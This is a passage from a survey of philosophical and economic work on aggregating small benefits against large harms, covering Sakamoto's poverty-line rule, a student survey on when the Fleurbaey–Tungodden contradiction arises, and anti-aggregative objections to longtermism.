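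Defenders of leximin have a harder time justifying a policy that lowers a million people from 100 to 11 so that one person can go from 10 to 10.01. They can reply that such a choice would be unusual, because a society that can take that much from a million people can normally do more for the worst-off person, and leximin would then favor the policy that does. But well-being is not always transferable. A severely ill patient may gain very little from any treatment, however much others give up, and in that case leximin does require the sacrifice.

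### Requiring a share of the population to gain

In the January 2025 version of his paper, Sakamoto asks how much aggregation a rule can allow if we drop Replication Invariance. He distinguishes two principles. Quantitative aggregation requires that large gains to some fixed number of people justify one person's small loss, however large the population is. Ratio aggregation requires this only when the gainers make up some fixed share of the population.

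Quantitative aggregation conflicts with Minimal Non-Aggregation even without Replication Invariance or the Pigou–Dalton condition. Suppose a gain of 3 to one of the worst-off justifies a loss of 1 to each of the best-off, and gains of 50 to ten people justify a loss of 1 to anyone. Suppose also that there are 51 poor people and 2,040 rich people.

| Stage | 51 poor people | 2,040 rich people |
|---|---|---|
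| Original distribution | 5 | 200 |
| After each poor person has gained 3 in turn | 8 | 149 |
| After each poor person has lost 1 four times | 4 | 199 |

Each poor person's loss comes with a gain of 50 to a different group of ten rich people, so every rich person gains exactly once. No step makes things worse, yet everyone ends up with 1 less than at the start, which contradicts Weak Pareto. The argument works without copying the population because the two principles apply to populations of every size. Giving up Replication Invariance therefore helps only someone who is willing to let the required number of gainers rise with the population.

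With ratio aggregation, Sakamoto finds a rule that works. It ranks distributions of a population by

w × (sum of xᵢ − θ for everyone below the poverty line θ) + (1 − w) × (average well-being),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend on the size of the population. The first part is the total shortfall, counted as a negative number.

A gain of 3 to one person below the line raises the first part by 3w, whatever the size of the population. If everyone above the line loses 1, the average falls by at most 1, so if w is large enough, their losses cannot outweigh the poor person's gain, however many of them there are. But if a fixed share of the population gains a lot, the average rises by a fixed amount, which can outweigh one person's small loss if w is not too large.

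Both requirements must hold for the same w. Let G be the large gain and L the small loss in both principles, and let s be the share of people who must gain. In a large population, w/(1 − w) must be at least about L/G to protect the worst-off and at most about sG/L to allow aggregation, so a suitable weight exists only if roughly (L/G)² ≤ s. For example, with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, at least about a ninth of the population must gain.

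With w = 1/4 and a poverty line at 20, the rule gives both of the moderate verdicts that looked easy to combine at the outset. It forbids lowering the worst-off person from 10 to 5 to give tiny gains to any number of people at 100, and it forbids lowering a million people from 100 to 11 to give one person an extra 0.01.

This rule also has the drawback that copying a population can reverse the ranking, because the total shortfall grows while the average stays the same. For five people, it ranks (0; 200, 200, 200, 200) above (3; 100, 100, 100, 100), but it reverses that ranking once there are 80 copies of each.

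Because the total shortfall grows with the number of poor people, the rule also protects the better-off less when many people are poor. Suppose a million people are at 10 and four million at 100. Raising each of the poor by 0.001 reduces the total shortfall by 1,000, which adds 250 to the value of the distribution. Lowering the other four million to 20 reduces the average by 64, which subtracts only 48. The exchange is therefore an improvement under the rule, which prevents the tyranny of non-aggregation when the gain goes to one poor person but not when it goes to a million.

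Sakamoto worries about the opposite case, in which one person suffers greatly for the benefit of everyone else. In his example, a nation called Omelas, the poverty line is 0 and w is 0.2. The rule ranks an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100. Part of the problem comes from ratio aggregation itself, because applying it repeatedly turns a series of small losses into a severe one. Sakamoto suggests transforming well-being in the average so that its value approaches an upper limit, but then even large gains to people who are already well off would be almost worthless. He also replies that human well-being probably has limits, that public policies rarely help a majority greatly by ruining one person, and that different parameters might avoid the example.

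## How large a population must be for the conflict to arise: survey answers and future generations

The proof in the 2010 paper works by copying a population, and it puts no limit on the number of copies, so the conflict might appear only in populations larger than any real one. To investigate this, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and the economist Frank Cowell replaced the unspecified gains and losses in the conditions with fixed amounts and calculated a population size at which the contradiction is certain to appear. They then asked students in London and Bergen which amounts they would choose. The first version of the study, *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (2010), reports that a majority rejected both tyrannies.

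### A contradiction among a million people

The questionnaire used incomes in place of well-being, with poor people on £10,000 a year and well-off people on £50,000. Two numbers, G and M, describe a person's opinions. G is the smallest gain to one poor person that justifies taking £1 from each of the well-off, however many they are. M is the smallest number of well-off people whose gains of £100 each justify taking £1 from one poor person.

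Suppose someone answers £100 for G and 100 people for M, and lives in a society with 10,200 poor people and 1,020,000 well-off people. There are 100 well-off people for each poor person, so M and Replication Invariance imply that it is acceptable to take £1 from every poor person and give every well-off person £100. The rest follows the earlier argument with transfers. In each round, one poor person gains £100 while each well-off person loses £1, as G allows. The poor person then shares the gain equally among all the poor, who get about a penny each.

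| Stage | 10,200 poor people | 1,020,000 well-off people |
|---|---|---|
| Original incomes | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| After the change that M allows | £9,999 | £50,100 |
| After 101 rounds of the change that G allows | £9,999.99 | £49,999 |

Everyone is now poorer, but the person who gave these answers cannot consistently reject any of the steps. With these sums of money, a population of 102 × G × (M + 1) people, or 1,030,200 in the example, is enough to produce the contradiction. The researchers call this critical size n*. It is an upper limit, since a different argument might produce a contradiction in a smaller population.

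The critical size grows in proportion to G and nearly in proportion to M. It is 2,040 for someone who answers £10 and one person, 10.3 million for £1,000 and 100 people, and about a billion for £10,000 and 1,000 people. The population of Norway is below 10.3 million and that of the United Kingdom is well above it. If each country's ranking covered only its own residents, this argument would therefore apply to someone who answered £1,000 and 100 people in the United Kingdom, but not in Norway.

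### What the students answered

The students' thresholds varied widely. Among those who rejected both tyrannies, 37.1% gave a value of G below a tenth of the median and 15.1% gave one more than ten times the median. For M, the shares were 44.6% and 35.9%, so only about a fifth of the M values were within a factor of ten of the median. Because n* depends on the product of G and M, a typical critical size is a poor guide to any particular student's. Neither family income nor the students' own prospects predicted their thresholds. The researchers presented their distribution of n* as a preliminary estimate that would shift if the amounts in the questionnaire changed.

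More than a fifth of the answers for M were the lowest possible, a single person. Some students simply added up the amounts and explained that society as a whole comes out £99 ahead. Others defended the gain to the poor person by saying that a pound does more for someone with a low income. This utilitarian reason supports the poor person only while the number of people paying is small enough. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, raising one person's income from £10,000 to £20,000 adds about as much well-being as 35,000 people on £50,000 lose by paying £1 each. A student who reasoned this way may have rejected the tyranny of aggregation only for the numbers of people they pictured.

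The students could also avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the background conditions. Some objected to transfers from someone on £50,000 to someone on £10,000 because income should reflect contribution, because the richer person had not agreed, or because redistribution weakens incentives. These are objections to taking people's money, and most no longer apply if the numbers stand for well-being and nobody has a special right to a particular level. The researchers thought such students might be persuaded to accept the transfer principle and Replication Invariance without changing their values of G and M. Concern about the absolute number of poor people is different, because it conflicts with Replication Invariance itself.

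About half the students saw the two scenarios in reverse order, to guard against one answer influencing the next. The researchers also cited earlier evidence that questionnaires and behaviour in experiments support the same conclusions about social preferences. But the students were answering hypothetical questions about a pound, and the contradiction appears only when those answers apply to thousands or millions of people at once. The survey is good evidence that many people find both tyrannies unacceptable, but weaker evidence of what limits they would set if they saw the combined implications of their answers.

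Asheim has suggested that future people may number 10 million times the present world population. If a ranking has to cover all of them together, the population exceeds every respondent's n*. Even someone who demanded £50,000 for one poor person and 10 billion well-off gainers would face the contradiction. Anyone who wants to judge the whole future at once therefore cannot restrict the ranking to populations of moderate size.

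### Small benefits for the far future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version. They estimate that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, and they consider a quadrillion a more reasonable figure. They claim that the option with the best expected effects on the far future is usually both the best option overall and the one we ought to choose. They present both claims as compatible with a wide range of moral views.

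Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, disputes this compatibility. His term "anti-aggregative" covers limited aggregation as well as views that never add up competing claims. In his first example, Lisa has a million dollars from a will to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years. Anti-aggregative views tell her to save the life. A longtermist who adds up all effects and counts them equally would choose the foundation.

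Heikkinen thinks the choice facing Lisa's foundation is similar in structure to preventing human extinction, even though the stakes for future people are their whole lives. He argues that coming into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does, so humanity's survival gives moderate benefits to a vast number of people. The similarity depends heavily on this comparison. Some philosophers hold that existence cannot benefit anyone, in which case future people have no claim to be created, and others would value a happy life far more than a rise in income.

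### Ten patients and a hundred million others

Uncertainty adds a second source of conflict, because nobody can reliably shape the far future. Anti-aggregative views then need a way to measure claims under risk. They can assess claims ex ante, by how much an action improves each particular person's prospects, or ex post, by what someone would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever that turns out to be.

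Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the difference between assessing claims ex ante and ex post with a case about five doses of medicine. Bernard will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. The same doses could vaccinate five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, since each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one person dies whichever option we choose, and the two claims are equal.

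Heikkinen prefers ex ante assessment, following an argument by the philosopher Johann Frick. Suppose a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails in 1% of cases, and nobody can know in advance which children it will fail. Another works for everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. Both lead to 10,000 deaths, so they rank equally ex post. The first is better ex ante, because no particular child is certain to die.

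The main example in *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) is about a philanthropist called Arthur. He can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients or fund research on the security of artificial intelligence. The research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, from one in a million to five in ten million. Multiplying the reduction by the population gives 50 lives saved in expectation, five times as many as the treatment saves.

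| Assessment | Claims of the ten patients | Claims of the 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each avoids almost certain death | Each avoids a risk of 1 in 2 million |
| Ex post, if each person's risk were independent | Ten deaths avoided | About 50 deaths avoided |
| Ex post, with a single catastrophe | Ten deaths avoided | Almost certainly no deaths avoided, with a 1 in 2 million chance of 100 million |

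Ex ante, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as anyone else's. On a view that never aggregates, Arthur should therefore treat the patients. Limited aggregation has the same implication if the tiny risks are irrelevant next to near-certain death. On Curran's proposed test, a claim is relevant only if someone could permissibly protect that interest of their own instead of saving another person from the larger harm. If a child is choking across the road, a passer-by may not refuse to help because of a very small chance of being hit by a car. Likewise, none of the 100 million may let a patient die to avoid a one-in-two-million risk.

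The case for favouring the patients is less obvious under ex post assessment. If the risks were independent, Arthur could expect about 50 deaths to result from treating the patients, and Curran accepts that he ought then to fund the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million separate claims against death, each discounted to one two-millionth of its strength, and again finds them too weak to be relevant.

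Discounting claims by their probability is open to question. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Curran's working paper, asked why an ex post assessment should involve probabilities, since either 100 million people die or nobody does. The reply was that an assessment cannot guide a decision if it has to wait for the outcome. Ignoring probability would also be far too restrictive. Curran points out that a new flight path creates a tiny risk of killing someone on an island below, and without discounting, that person's claim against death would always outweigh the passengers' convenience.

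Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, also thinks it matters whether risks are shared. She compares a ship carrying 1,000 people with a disease that threatens 1,000 people. In both cases, we can lower each person's risk of death by one in a thousand, so the expected benefit is one life. But the chance of saving at least one person is one in a thousand for the ship and about 63% for the disease. Moreno argues that reducing extinction risk is like helping the ship, because extinction would prevent all later generations at once.

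Moreno starts from a much stricter view than Curran's. Following John Taurek, she holds that an outcome can be better or worse only for someone, so five deaths are not worse than one from any person's point of view. The size of the future still matters on this view, because a future with vastly more people than the present probably also contains the person with the worst life and the person we could benefit most. Moreno would therefore give priority to people in the far future if the chance of successfully helping them were not so low. She settles on the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, where there are many people to help and the chances of success may still be reasonable.

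Curran extends the argument to contractualism, Scanlon's theory that actions must be justifiable to each person they affect, and argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that the theory is largely incompatible with longtermism.

### How longtermists can reply

Greaves and MacAskill rely on the idea that ordinary moral restrictions give way when enough is at stake. Most people agree that one may lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen observes that in such examples each person who benefits has a claim at least as strong as the person who loses. The idea is much less convincing as a reason to let one person die to prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, even if the total harm from the nails is enormous.

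They also argue that tiny benefits can create obligations. Voting in a general election or joining an important protest may barely improve any other person's prospects, yet people sometimes ought to do it. Heikkinen answers that someone can hold an anti-aggregative view without dismissing small benefits. Under limited aggregation, people can be obliged to vote but still be obliged to skip the vote if someone nearby is dying.

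Anti-aggregative views are usually about what we ought to do, so a longtermist could fall back on the claim that the far-future option might still be best, even if nobody has to choose it. Heikkinen replies that these views may make it wrong to choose the best option, in which case the fact that it is best no longer guides anyone's choice. He advises longtermists to argue against anti-aggregative views instead of trying to accommodate them, because nearly every real proposal for helping the far future involves small benefits or small probabilities.

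Heikkinen may have conceded more to longtermists than this advice suggests. Frick treats the strongest individual claim as one consideration among several, and does not give identified people absolute priority over statistical lives. Heikkinen therefore assumes, to keep his example plausible, that the far-future donation has a higher expected value than cash for poor families, but not an overwhelmingly higher one. Longtermists believe that the difference usually is overwhelming, so a mixed view like Frick's could still favor the far-future donation in the cases they care about most.

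Curran considers the objection that some catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, may be quite likely over long periods. She replies that future people's claims are weak because a donation changes the risk so little, whatever the initial risk. Her conclusion therefore depends on how much a project can actually reduce the risk. Anti-aggregative views might support a project that could reduce a large risk to future people substantially and predictably.

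### What the theorem adds

Heikkinen, Curran and Moreno argue from cases and principles about individual claims. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem concerns how to rank distributions for populations of equal, finite size, with no risk and no question about who will exist. It therefore does not apply directly to Arthur's choice, and still less to extinction, which changes how many people ever live.

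We could apply the dilemma to Arthur by using each person's expected well-being in place of their actual well-being, with death counting as 0 and survival as 100. Treating the patients puts them at almost 100 and everyone else at 99.9999. Funding the research leaves the patients at 0 and raises everyone else to 99.99995, so a few people lose a lot while many others each gain a tiny amount. Someone who would protect even one such patient, however many others would gain, is close to accepting Minimal Non-Aggregation for expected well-being. If they also accept the four background conditions for expected well-being, they must reject Minimal Aggregation for it.

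The 500-person argument also has a counterpart here. Suppose a million donors each face Arthur's choice, with different patients and a different, independent catastrophe threatening the same 100 million people. If every donor treats the patients, they save 10 million lives, but the chance that at least one catastrophe strikes is about 63%. If they all fund research instead, it is about 39%. The 24-percentage-point difference amounts to about 24 million lives in expectation. Together, the donors' decisions to treat patients give each of the 100 million people a very strong claim, even though none of these people had a claim strong enough to compete with a patient's in any single donor's choice.

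A defender of limited aggregation can answer that the donors should consider their choices together, but this brings back the difficulty about sets of options. Curran and Heikkinen are also concerned mainly with what we ought to do. Someone who denies that obligations follow a single ranking of outcomes can accept the theorem without changing their view of Arthur's case, but they still have to explain what the million donors should do.

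Evaluating extinction requires a further premise about how to compare populations of different sizes. If maximin were applied directly, the birth of anyone slightly below the present minimum would count as a change for the worse, even if that person had a very good life. Adding any number of people above the minimum would make no difference. Zuber's population-adjusted egalitarianism still focuses on the lowest level of well-being but trades it off against the number of people.

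Asheim and Zuber use rank-discounting for such comparisons. Suppose the factor is again 1.01, so that the weights never add up to more than 101, and set zero well-being at the level where an extra life makes things neither better nor worse. A thousand people at 100 then have a total value of nearly 10,100, while the total for people at 1 stays below 101, however many there are. Because the sum of its weights is limited, the rule avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

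But a billion more people at 100 would add less than 0.005% to the value of the first thousand. With weights like these, the number of future people provides almost no support for longtermism. The worst-off among them would still matter a great deal, because each person's weight depends on their rank, not on when they live.
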